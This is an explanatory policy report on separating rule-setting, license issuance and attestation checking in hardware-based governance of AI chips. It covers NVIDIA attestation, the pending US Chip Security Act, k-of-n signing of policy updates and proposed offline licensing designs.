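# Separating rule-setting, license issuance and attestation checking in the governance of AI chips

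## How can anyone control an AI chip after it has been sold, and which powers does that create?

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic needed to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which data-center owners buy by the thousand, and the American company NVIDIA designs more of them than anyone else. Governments regulate these chips mainly at the border. The United States, for example, requires an export license, a legal permission to ship, before an advanced chip may go to certain countries. Once the chip has left, officials often cannot tell where it is. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it indisputable that chips reach unauthorized countries, including China, though nobody knows how many chips do.

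One answer is to build part of the control into the chip. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed on-chip mechanisms to manage national security risks from AI in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). In December 2024 it published *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a working paper on combining such controls with privacy and competitiveness. Later proposals go further. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that work only while they hold a current authorization. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie discuss an extra processor beside the AI chip that could make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do, which they see as most useful between states.

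All of these designs depend on secret keys, and whoever holds the keys gains power over people who have already bought their chips. Some of this technology is in commercial use as of December 2026. Current NVIDIA chips can prove their identity and report which firmware (the low-level software on the chip) they run. Requiring chips to have a license to keep running is still only a proposal.

### One chip through one cycle

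Everything in the cycle depends on digital signatures. The signer has two matching numbers, a signing key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, the signer's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint, which changes if a single character of the file changes, and combines the fingerprint with the signing key. Anyone with the public key can then check that exactly this file was signed with the matching signing key. As long as the underlying mathematics holds, nobody can work out the signing key from the public key. Even if the signature is valid, the file may be harmful, and the person who used the key may have stolen it or acted under orders.

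When a chip in a data center powers on, it first runs a small program that the factory fixed in read-only memory. This program loads the firmware, checks its signature using the chipmaker's public key and halts if the check fails. This procedure, called secure boot, prevents the owner from replacing the firmware with their own version, even though they can unplug or destroy the chip.

A signature check alone does not keep old, flawed firmware off a chip. If version 5 had a flaw that let owners skip a restriction, and the chipmaker fixed it in version 6, version 5 would still carry a genuine signature. The usual remedy is a counter in the chip that can only go up, so once version 6 has run, the chip rejects earlier versions. A second remedy is for someone outside the chip to check whether its firmware version has been revoked. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a revoked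 status means that a driver or firmware version is "no longer usable" and that the user must switch to another. Unlike the counter, which works on a chip that never goes online, this check can detect an old version only when someone requests a report from the chip.

The chip also needs an identity. During manufacture it receives its own signing key, which never leaves the hardware. The chipmaker certifies that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of this model by signing a short file called a certificate. Without the certificate, someone could generate keys on a laptop and pass it off as a thousand GPUs. NVIDIA runs the certificate system for its own devices, according to its page on NVIDIA Device Identity Services.

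Once its firmware is running, the chip can produce an attestation, a signed report about its identity, firmware and state. Whoever requests the report sends a fresh random number, which the chip includes in the signed report so that nobody can replay an old report after the chip has changed. A verifier then compares the reported fingerprints with reference values, a list of fingerprints known to be good. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents the fields in the result, which include the random number, the hardware model, a unique device identifier and whether secure boot is on.

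According to NVIDIA, attestation shows that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. A regulator would usually want to know more, such as which country the chip is in, who rents it and what it is training. Establishing some of those facts requires other instruments, and establishing others would require firmware that records much more than today's does.

From here on the cycle is hypothetical. A license issuer sees that the chip passed and signs a license, a file that lets this one chip run for a limited time or amount of work. The chip checks the signature against its stored copy of the issuer's public key and starts the customer's job. Near the limit, the data center asks for another license, probably with a new attestation. If none arrives, the chip stops or slows down. An earlier version of the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* left this check to firmware and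 existing security hardware, which its designers considered the fastest route to an off-switch. But they worried that a skilled physical attacker could defeat a single point of control, so their 2025 design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and each one checks the authorization for itself.

### Who does what in an attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives engineers a common vocabulary for the reporting half of this cycle. It was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, but its status is "Informational", so nobody is required to follow it. It defines seven roles by what each one produces or uses, and it uses "evidence" for what other writers call an attestation.

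| Role | What it does | Who fills it for an NVIDIA GPU today |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The GPU, with software on its host computer |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device measures and signs honestly | NVIDIA, through device certificates |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the known-good fingerprints | NVIDIA |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | NVIDIA's cloud service, or a verifier that a customer or another company runs |
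| Verifier owner | Sets the policy for appraising evidence | Whoever runs that verifier |
| Relying party | Acts on the result, for example by releasing data | The GPU's owner or a cloud customer |
| Relying party owner | Sets the policy for acting on the result | The same owner or customer |

The two owners matter for governance because each writes a policy, the machine-readable rules that decide a case. The verifier's owner sets the rules for whether the evidence is good enough, and the relying party's owner sets the rules for what follows from a good or bad result. A bank and a hospital might accept the same verifier's result and act on it differently. In a licensing scheme, the issuer would be the relying party, and its owner would decide which chips deserve a license. RFC 9334 itself has no role for issuing operating licenses.

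RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) allows one entity to hold several of its seven roles, and several entities to share one, in any combination. That is sensible in a technical vocabulary, since a company checking its own laptops has no reason to split the work. But it also allows a system to follow RFC 9334 faithfully while a single company controls nearly every role.

NVIDIA's present system comes close to that. The company's *Architecture Overview* describes one service that stores the signed reference values, another that checks attestations and returns signed results, and a third that reports whether the certificate behind a reference value is still valid. NVIDIA signs the reference values itself, according to its introduction to the service. An IETF wiki page lists the same NVIDIA address as the source of both reference values and endorsements.

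Customers can run the verifying software on their own machines or have another firm do the checking, which takes only the verifying role away from NVIDIA. Intel's Trust Authority service can check NVIDIA GPUs with a local verifier, but Intel says this verifier still depends on NVIDIA's service for certificate status and for the reference values it checks the GPUs against.

### What exists in December 2026

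The nearest thing to ongoing oversight of sold chips is a commercial monitoring product, NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported its general release in May. Owners who opt in install a small open-source program on the machines that hold their GPUs. The program sends data on power, temperature, errors and configuration to NVIDIA's cloud, and the service checks firmware integrity daily or on demand. NVIDIA offers the service free for its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of data-center chips, but attestation is available only on the last two.

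The program can read data but cannot change anything. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as optional software that customers install themselves, and said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware pointed out that if NVIDIA discovered through the service that some GPUs had been smuggled to China, it could not switch them off, though the data might help it work out how they got there. Smugglers also have little reason to install the program.

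Legislation may soon make some form of checking compulsory, at least for exported American chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to detect diverted chips. It was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense authorization act when Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described it in mid-November. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's own people told him in technical discussions that they could do it. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

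The Commerce Department could in principle satisfy the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of the Chip Security Act with inspections alone. The text, which the committee passed in March and Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts software, firmware, hardware and physical measures as a "chip security mechanism", including periodic audits at the buyer's site. It gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. The passages Rehman quotes are about detecting diversion and do not require chips to stop working without a license. Negotiators expected to release the final text of the defense act in December.

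CSET favors checking a chip's location by timing signals. Landmark servers at known places measure how quickly the chip replies, which limits how far away it can be. Inspectors would follow up the leads. The researchers consider the cost feasible but not trivial, and think the method's weaknesses have had too little attention. This, too, is a proposal for finding chips. Governments would need to demand operating licenses and the guarantee processors that Aarne and Petrie discuss, and chipmakers would need to build them.

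### The powers that control creates

A full licensing scheme would create nine powers. No statute or standard lists them together. Four come directly from the attestation roles, and the other five come from the license, the firmware and the law around them.

| Power | Key or office that carries it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making law | Legislature, and agencies with delegated authority | Export controls in force; US chip-security bills pending |
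| Writing policy | The office that drafts the machine-readable rules, and the key that signs them into a chip or verifier | Exists for attestation; proposed for limits on a chip's use |
| Signing firmware | The chipmaker's firmware signing key | Exists |
| Certifying device keys | The key at the root of the chipmaker's certificate system | Exists |
| Publishing reference values | The key that signs the list of good fingerprints | Exists |
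| Signing licenses | The license issuer's signing key | Proposed |
| Checking attestations | The verifier, and the key that signs its results | Exists |
| Auditing | An office with a right to enter sites and read records | Exists for exports; proposed for licensing keys and logs |
| Punishing | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | Exists for export offenses |

Making law is a separate power from writing the policy that turns it into rules a chip can apply. The House text calls for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", a phrase no chip can evaluate. Someone has to decide how often a chip must respond, how late a response may be and what happens if one is missed. These choices may affect an owner more than anything the legislature debated.

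Some of these powers come from holding a cryptographic key and others from holding an office, and they can be abused in different ways. A prosecutor needs evidence, a court and usually months, and the accused can appeal. A signature takes effect within seconds on every chip that accepts the key, even if the signer had no legal right to make it. The law can punish the signer afterwards, but it can't make the chip reject a valid signature.

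Holding one of these powers can also let a party exercise another. A party that signs firmware could release a version that skips the license check, and so would not need a license key. A party that certifies device keys could certify a key stored on an ordinary server, and a nonexistent chip would then pass inspection. A party that publishes reference values could add the fingerprint of altered firmware to the approved list. The number of separate offices in a scheme is therefore a poor measure of how far it divides power.

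*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, is still a standard reference in computer security. It explains that to learn whether a user can get at a file, one must ask whether the user has access, then whether the user can change the list of those who have access, then whether the user can change who may change that list, and so on. For a chip, the first question is who holds the private key that signs licenses. The next is who can replace the public key the chip uses to check them, and on many designs that is whoever signs the firmware.

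### Separation of duties

Separation of privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder call it, is an old remedy in computer security for concentrated power. They credit the computer scientist Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or organizations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

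David Clark and David Wilson drew on accounting practice in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses worry less about leaked secrets than about fraud and error, and guard against these by giving different steps of a transaction to different people. One employee authorizes a purchase, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth approves payment. A thief who wanted the company to pay for goods that never arrived would have to falsify several records kept by other people. Clark and Wilson's rules also bar anyone who can create or certify a procedure from carrying it out. They acknowledged that the method fails if the employees collude.

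Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no one party can complete it alone. The term covers both requiring several parties to approve the same decision and assigning different steps to different parties, but these protect against different things. Requiring several approvals means that more than one party judges the decision. In chip governance this takes the form of k-of-n approval, under which a license or a new policy takes effect only if at least k of n named parties sign it. Splitting the steps adds a second source of facts. A verifier that does not issue licenses has less reason to pass a doubtful chip, and an auditor who counts the machines in a hall can compare the count with the list of licenses. If five signers all rely on one verifier's report, a false report would mislead all five.

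The CSET researchers apply the second idea by recommending that a third party certified by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security run the landmark and reporting servers. They argue that a chip designer running the servers would have a conflict of interest because it would be reporting on its own customers.

### Permitting and stopping

Dividing the power to permit among several parties often makes it easier to stop a license, because the more signatures it requires, the fewer parties are needed to block it. If k of n parties must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can block the license by doing nothing. With three of five signatures required, any three parties can grant a license and any three can prevent one. If four must sign, two can prevent it, and if all five must sign, each holds a veto over every chip in the scheme. The same happens when a separate verifier, license issuer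 and publisher of reference values act in sequence, since any of the three can halt the process at its own step.

Expiring licenses make this more serious because the chips stop without anyone acting. A government that wanted to idle a rival's data center could let the licenses run out instead of sending a command, which could leave a record and which the owner might block by cutting the connection. Designers of off-switches also like expiry for this reason, since a smuggled chip kept off the network eventually stops. A chip with thirty days left on its license can keep running for up to thirty days after the issuer decides to cut off its owner.

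The opposite arrangement lets a chip run until it receives a signed order to stop. k-of-n approval then protects the owner, since k parties must agree to the order, but the owner can escape it by keeping it from reaching the chip. A designer has to choose whether the system will wrongly stop chips or wrongly let them run when messages fail to arrive.

The older literature supports both choices. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to refuse access by default, because a wrongful refusal is noticed quickly, while wrongful access may go unnoticed for a long time. But they also count "unauthorized denial of use", as a form of sabotage, among the three basic kinds of security violation. Their first point is persuasive when the risk is a stolen file, but noticing a wrongful refusal quickly helps little when the data center runs a hospital's diagnostic software.

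In one common arrangement, the device carries a verifier's result to the relying party, much as a traveler carries a passport. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways this can fail: the evidence may not satisfy the verifier's policy, the result may not satisfy the relying party's policy, or the verifier may be unreachable. Under a licensing scheme, an outage that outlasted the current licenses would stop the same chips as a deliberate refusal.

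## Who should make the rules, and who should sign them into the chip?

A legal duty goes through five stages before it changes what a chip does. A legislature passes a statute, an agency adds detail in a regulation, a drafting office turns the regulation into a machine-readable policy, the key holders sign the policy file, and the chip's owner installs it. People make choices at every stage, and an engineer's late choice can change the outcome more than a legislature's early one.

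In the United States, the first stage is under way for exported chips. For rules about what a chip may compute, the later stages exist only as proposals. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how an extra processor beside the AI chip could enforce such rules and accept changes to them. In the companion volume on international security, Aarne and Petrie work out how several states could share control of those changes.

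### What Congress would leave to the Commerce Department

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Representative Bill Huizenga's Chip Security Act by a vote of 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a revised text as an addition to the House's annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defense bill on July 22, according to Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

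Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the measures needed. Congressional leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the final defense act, and they expected to release its text within days. Until Congress passes that act, the duty to detect smuggled chips is only a proposal, and the final wording may differ from both the March and June texts.

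The June text keeps Commerce's one-year deadline for requiring a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-center chips sent abroad. Four kinds would count:

- inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks by signal timing
- anything else that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

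The bill calls the company statements "attestations", although they come from a company and not from a chip.

These options would distribute power very differently. Site inspections need no cryptographic key. With company statements, the firm that runs the chips also counts them. Timing checks need software or firmware that can respond to the landmark servers, and the chipmaker signs the firmware. Commerce could also impose different mechanisms on different regions and companies, so two neighboring data centers in Singapore might be subject to different rules.

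Commerce could waive the requirements. It would first have to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. It would also have to find that its other export powers could not deal with competing foreign chips. The bill would give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver but no vote on it.

Small changes in wording left more choices to Commerce. The March text quoted by Rehman called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text calls for it "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in a report that Commerce sends to Congress. A critic could have challenged Commerce under the March wording by showing that a stricter check was practicable, but the June wording makes Commerce's own recommendations the standard. The March text also required Commerce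 to demand a report whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, but the June text only permits it to. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, adds that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a buyer who knows the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Commerce could fix that in the regulation but does not have to.

Congress has also reduced what it asks for. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up replacement text from that July, moved the first deadline from 180 days to a year and let inspections and company statements count as mechanisms. It also removed from a required Commerce study the questions of how to verify what a chip is computing and how to change the way an illicitly acquired chip functions. Under both the draft and the June 2026 text, nothing in the act directs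 Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch".

That clause does not order Commerce to require kill switches, but it stops short of forbidding the department to do so. Elsewhere, the June text lets Commerce require "enhanced" mechanisms up to two years after an assessment, which is due two years after enactment. A future administration might argue that these mechanisms include remote shutdown. Its opponents would reply that Congress would not have singled out the kill switch if it had meant to allow one. Congress could settle the matter by writing that Commerce "may not require" kill switches.

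Owners would have few ways to contest Commerce's choices in court, because the June text adopts the administrative procedures of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempt Commerce's export-control work from the usual statutes on public comment and judicial review. The text restores some public comment by requiring proposed regulations within 270 days, which leaves 95 days to hear objections and write the final rule. Many of the owners are foreign, and the bill exempts chips inside the United States. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that Beijing had already objected to the plan to put the three chip measures into the defense act.

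Companies would then work out how the chosen mechanism operates, and they need not wait for a regulation. On November 30 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States (firms that specialize in renting out AI chips) to adopt its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software, according to Faisal. If Commerce chose timing checks, chipmakers could build on work by engineers who have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. NVIDIA would write any new firmware and sign it with its own key, since the June text doesn't require anyone else to approve it.

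### The numbers a legislature would not see

Even a statute that sets a precise number can leave the outcome undecided. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a system that halts a workload after 10^26 arithmetic operations. A legislature could adopt that figure as the most computation anyone may use to train a model without permission. No country enforces such a limit inside chips today.

A developer could evade the bare limit by stopping just short of it, saving the half-trained model and loading it the next day as the start of a "new" run. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require a delay, for example three months, before the chips may use outside data. A model that needs 10^27 operations would then take ten runs with nine delays between them, for a total of 27 months plus computing time. Petrie and Aarne put the minimum at 30 months because they count ten restarts instead of nine.

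The wait matters as much as the limit. If it lasts d months, reaching N times the limit takes at least (N − 1) × d months. The model that needs 10^27 operations would take at least nine months with a one-month wait and 54 with a six-month wait. An official could therefore cut the time from more than two years to nine months by editing one number in a policy file, without changing the 10^26 limit in the statute.

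To count operations, the system has to track how much computing contributed to a piece of data, including computing done on other chips. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a component called the interlock sits where data enters and leaves each chip, and keeps a log with a separate total for every chip that could have influenced the data. When a chip sends data, its interlock sends the log too. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and, for chips in both logs, keeps the higher total.

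Logging a separate total for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single counter, A would add the 3,000 reported by B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000. For a million chips, the log is about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips normally exchange.

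Someone still has to choose how each chip calculates its own total. Petrie and Aarne mention built-in performance counters, scanning the code that runs on the chip and estimating from power consumption, but these methods will not always agree. Someone also has to decide how much outside data may skip the wait, because users' questions and other small inputs arrive all the time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, fills two terabytes. An allowance of 100 gigabytes a day would let in a complete copy within 20 days, making the three-month wait useless. Petrie and Aarne want the system to log unexplained data so that it cannot build up in this way, but the policy would still have to set the permitted total.

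The design also exempts outside data from the three-month wait if an auditor vouches for it. The auditor inspects the data, perhaps only a random sample, and confirms that humans produced it. An auditor who wrongly vouched for a saved model would cancel the wait for that model, so whoever appoints the auditors or sets the sample size has some control over the limit itself.

Petrie and Aarne do not say which office should decide what. One possible division looks like this:

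| Stage | Decision in this example | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations without permission | Legislature |
| Regulation | Outside data waits three months, unless an approved auditor vouches for it | Agency |
| Policy | How chips count operations, how much data may skip the wait, how large a sample auditors inspect | Drafting office |
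| Signature | Whether this file really carries out the regulation | Key holders |
| Installation | When each chip loads the file, before the old one expires | Chip owner |

Legislators could write the intended result into the statute instead of picking all these numbers themselves. The statute might say, for instance, that no chain of runs may reach 10^27 operations in under two years. The drafters could then choose any wait and allowance that achieve this, and an auditor could check much of the policy against the law with simple arithmetic, which would show, for example, that a one-month wait is too short. The agency could also publish a permitted range for each number, so that a change outside the range would need a new regulation rather than just a new file.

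### Counting signatures

After the drafting office finishes a policy file, each chip must check that the right parties approved it. Petrie and Aarne publish a short algorithm for k-of-n approval, which requires valid signatures from at least k of the n authorized signers. The chip stores k and a list of the signers with their public keys. When a file arrives, the chip computes the file's fingerprint and goes through the attached signatures one by one. It skips signatures from parties that are not on the list or that it has already counted, and checks each remaining signature against the fingerprint and the signer's public key. It accepts the file as soon as signatures from k different parties have passed, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

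The algorithm can verify that k parties signed exactly this file, but not that they understood it. A minister who signs the file's fingerprint relies on staff who have read the code and confirmed that the file was built from it. A government without such staff can sign the file but cannot judge it independently.

As with licenses, when a change needs k of n approvals, n − k + 1 refusals block it, so it takes two refusals under a 4-of-5 rule and one under a 3-of-3 rule. Aarne and Petrie give n − k as the number of votes a state needs for a veto, which is one too few. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 votes to block it, because with only 33 the other 67 can still pass the change.

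In a k-of-n scheme, a change needs k of the n signers to approve it, and n − k + 1 refusals block it. These two thresholds always add up to n + 1, so a scheme can raise both only by adding signers, as a move from 3-of-3 to 4-of-5 does. A thief likewise needs k keys to forge an update, and accidentally losing n − k + 1 keys makes any further update impossible. A 4-of-5 scheme can still issue updates after losing one key, while a 3-of-3 scheme cannot.

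The most sensitive update is one that changes the approval rule. Petrie and Aarne's design allows an update to replace the list of signers or change k, the number of signatures required. Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, three signers could approve an update that removes the other two, and would then control all later updates.

As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne also suggest requiring more signatures for some updates than for others, with a supermajority for an update to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a fixed range. In the training example, any three of five signers might be able to set the wait between two and six months, while a new way of counting operations might need four and a new list of signers all five. Changing the list should never be easier than changing the policy, because a group that loses the vote on the policy could otherwise change the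 list and vote again. But if changing the list requires unanimity, a signer that has stopped responding or come under someone else's control can block its own removal.

### Getting owners to install the change

A signed update has no effect until the chip loads it, and an owner who dislikes the new rules has a reason to delay. Voluntary installation is enough if the chip only has to report truthfully, since its attestation will show which rules it follows. If the chip has to enforce the new rules, there must be a deadline for installing them.

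Petrie and Aarne would attach the deadline to the operating license. Each license would name the oldest firmware version it accepts, so a chip with older firmware would have to update before it could use the next license. With three-month licenses, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licenses would bring rules into force faster but give operators more work, especially at sites that keep their chips off the internet for security. Such sites could carry the files in by hand or receive them over a one-way link that only lets data in.

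The chip also needs a way to measure time. Petrie and Aarne consider using a secure clock or counting the chip's working cycles. The weakness of counting cycles is that an owner could leave a chip idle and save its permitted use until after the rules have changed.

Aarne and Petrie propose giving each update its own lifetime, for example three months, after which the chip locks down unless it has received a new update. Early updates might last only a month so that the signers could correct mistakes quickly. Later ones could last longer, unless AI began to develop so fast that the rules needed constant revision.

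Aarne and Petrie also consider dropping the forced deadline. Owners would report which rules their chips follow, and other states would retaliate against those who fell behind. This removes the risk of a lockdown, but it rewards delay. If chips can return to old versions, an owner can install the update, report it and then go back. If they can't, a state can wait to install the update until its rivals have done so, and in the meantime only its chips can break the new rules.

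### What happens when the approvers disagree

Aarne and Petrie call the signers approvers and have major states or blocs of states in mind for the role. The factory puts the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor, and every approver must sign any change to the rules. Unanimity protects each approver against rules aimed at it, such as a slowdown of the type of chip it mainly uses. But it also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide how strict the rules are, because that approver won't sign anything stricter. Adding approvers makes abuse harder but slows agreement. Smaller states might share one signature as a bloc.

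The alternative is to let a supermajority approve changes. That would keep one reluctant state from blocking a necessary rule, and might help prevent a dangerous concentration of power in a single country. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto anyway, since a supermajority could otherwise pass rules that force a leading AI developer to share its technology.

Requiring unanimous approval is dangerous when updates expire. If the approvers fail to agree on the next update before the current one expires, every chip in the scheme locks down, including the chips of states that were ready to sign. An approver could use the approaching deadline to extract concessions, especially if it had secretly freed its own chips from the rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the current update, which keeps the existing rules in place while talks continue.

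The threshold for an extension creates a problem of its own. Suppose all approvers agree on a stricter update. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old version as well and keeps using it in some of its data centers. Those chips see a valid extension and cannot know that a newer update exists. If there are three approvers, the options are:

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to keep the old rules alive in secret | Approvers needed to stop all chips by refusing |
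|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

A higher threshold makes the secret extension harder and the lockdown easier. Aarne and Petrie note that with a threshold of 2 of 3, two approvers could still refuse to extend and make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome this leverage, for instance if the two wanted more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

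Two other remedies do not change the threshold. Chips could report which version they run and block any return to an older one, but a state could still claim that chips it had moved to a secret site were lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could be kept inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting files. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, but they say that proving a key has not signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. In that case, one undisclosed copy would defeat the scheme.

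A low threshold for extensions seems less dangerous than a high one, provided that extensions are short and chips report their versions. A secret extension helps a cheat gradually and leaves traces that others can look for, while a lockdown affects all states at once, including those that did nothing wrong.

The choice also affects bargaining power, because each approver compares a proposed rule with what happens if no one signs. If the chips lock down, the approver that depends least on AI can hold out longest. If the old rules continue, approvers who prefer them can wait, and a stricter rule may never pass. An extension rule therefore prevents a sudden stop but favors whatever the approvers agreed to first.

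Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto in full. Frontier AI development would then continue only while every major power consented, which some would consider appropriate for a technology that could endanger everyone. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more workable if the veto covered only chips used for research and development. Chips that run finished models for hospitals or power grids would keep operating under rules that forbid research.

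### Limits on what later rules can do

When an update expires, the chip could return to a restrictive set of rules that still permits small computations, rather than lock down. Aarne and Petrie call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights, because no later majority could take that minimum away. If the baseline were generous enough, the scheme might not need extensions, and states might accept k-of-n voting without a veto. A state that disliked a new rule could decline the update and operate under the baseline. A major power would probably still refuse to join if operating under the baseline meant giving up frontier research indefinitely.

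It is hard to decide how much the fallback should allow. It has to leave owners noticeably better off than a lockdown would, but not so well off that they can ignore every later rule and lose little. Because nobody can revoke the fallback, nobody can force owners to fix a security flaw in it. Aarne and Petrie expect the fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology.

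Signers could also bind their successors by making some kinds of update impossible. However, such restrictions are hard to state in terms a chip can check. For example, many governments would want a guarantee that no rule may disadvantage a particular state, but no one knows how to write that as code.

A much simpler restriction is to allow rules only to become looser, which Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet. It needs little new machinery, because if the designers leave out the forced deadline, owners will install only the updates that give them more freedom. No future group of signers could use an update to add surveillance or shut down a rival. But the signers also could not force owners to install a security fix, or tighten the rules when new evidence of danger appeared.

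A ratchet therefore makes sense only if the first rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major AI incident that convinces governments of the danger but leaves its extent unclear. New chips might then block every workload above a moderate size, and the signers would add exceptions as particular uses proved safe. The strict rules would apply at first to a small share of the world's chips, perhaps in data centers that run only approved models, and research would move to the new chips later. Even strict first rules could become too loose as training methods improve. If the first limit were 10^26 operations, the signers could raise it to 10^27 but could never lower it to 10^25, even if developers learned to train a dangerous model with that many operations.

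## Who should issue the licenses?

A policy sets general terms, while the license issuer decides at every renewal whether a particular data center keeps running. Operating licenses are still a proposal, but engineers have described in some detail how a chip would handle one.

In January 2024, CNAS and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, each published a report proposing the idea. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, developed it into a detailed design called "offline licensing". Petrie wanted the simplest version that a chipmaker could send to existing chips as a firmware update, and estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. The chip needs secure boot, a version counter that can only increase, and some permanent memory that its owner can't rewrite. NVIDIA's public documents suggest that its H100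 data-center chip has all three, but they do not make clear how much of that memory is free.

### From license to halt

Petrie's license is a small file that the regulator signs. Its three fields are the identity number of the chip it licenses, the license's own number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track running time closely, which makes them easy to base rules on.

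When the chip starts up, or uses up its last allowance, it looks in its memory for a license and checks four things:

- the identity number in the license matches the chip's own
- the license number is higher than that of any license the chip has used before
- the allowance is reasonable, for example not negative
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware

If the license passes, the chip permanently records the license number and adds the allowance to a usage meter. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. If there is none, the chip reports an error and performs no computation. Owners could store several licenses on a chip to avoid interrupting work at each renewal. Switching the chip off erases any allowance left on the meter.

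The first check keeps an owner from using one license on many chips, the second from using it twice on the same chip, and the fourth from forging a license. But because the second check accepts any higher number, a license with the highest possible number would make the chip reject every license after it. An issuer, or a thief with the issuer's key, could therefore permanently disable a chip with a file that looks like an ordinary license. Making the chip accept only the next few numbers in sequence would prevent this.

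*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) keeps this structure but adds options. The meter could count energy, arithmetic operations or data moved between chips, and a chip with several meters would be harder to fool. A limit on traffic between chips would mainly affect large training runs, which spread one job over thousands of chips. A chip without a license might only slow down or lose one ability, such as fast memory transfers.

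*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* changed how a chip recognizes a used license. Each security block on the chip generates a fresh random number and sends it out, and the issuer signs a license valid only for that number. The chip therefore no longer has to keep a permanent record of used licenses. But the issuer can't prepare licenses in advance, and has to answer whenever a chip powers on, because every block starts with an allowance of zero. Petrie had suggested a similar exchange in 2024 for chips without suitable memory.

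### How long a license should last

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles but doesn't specify a clock speed. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts 10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days. A chip running continuously needs about 54 licenses a year, so 100,000 chips need about 5.4 million.

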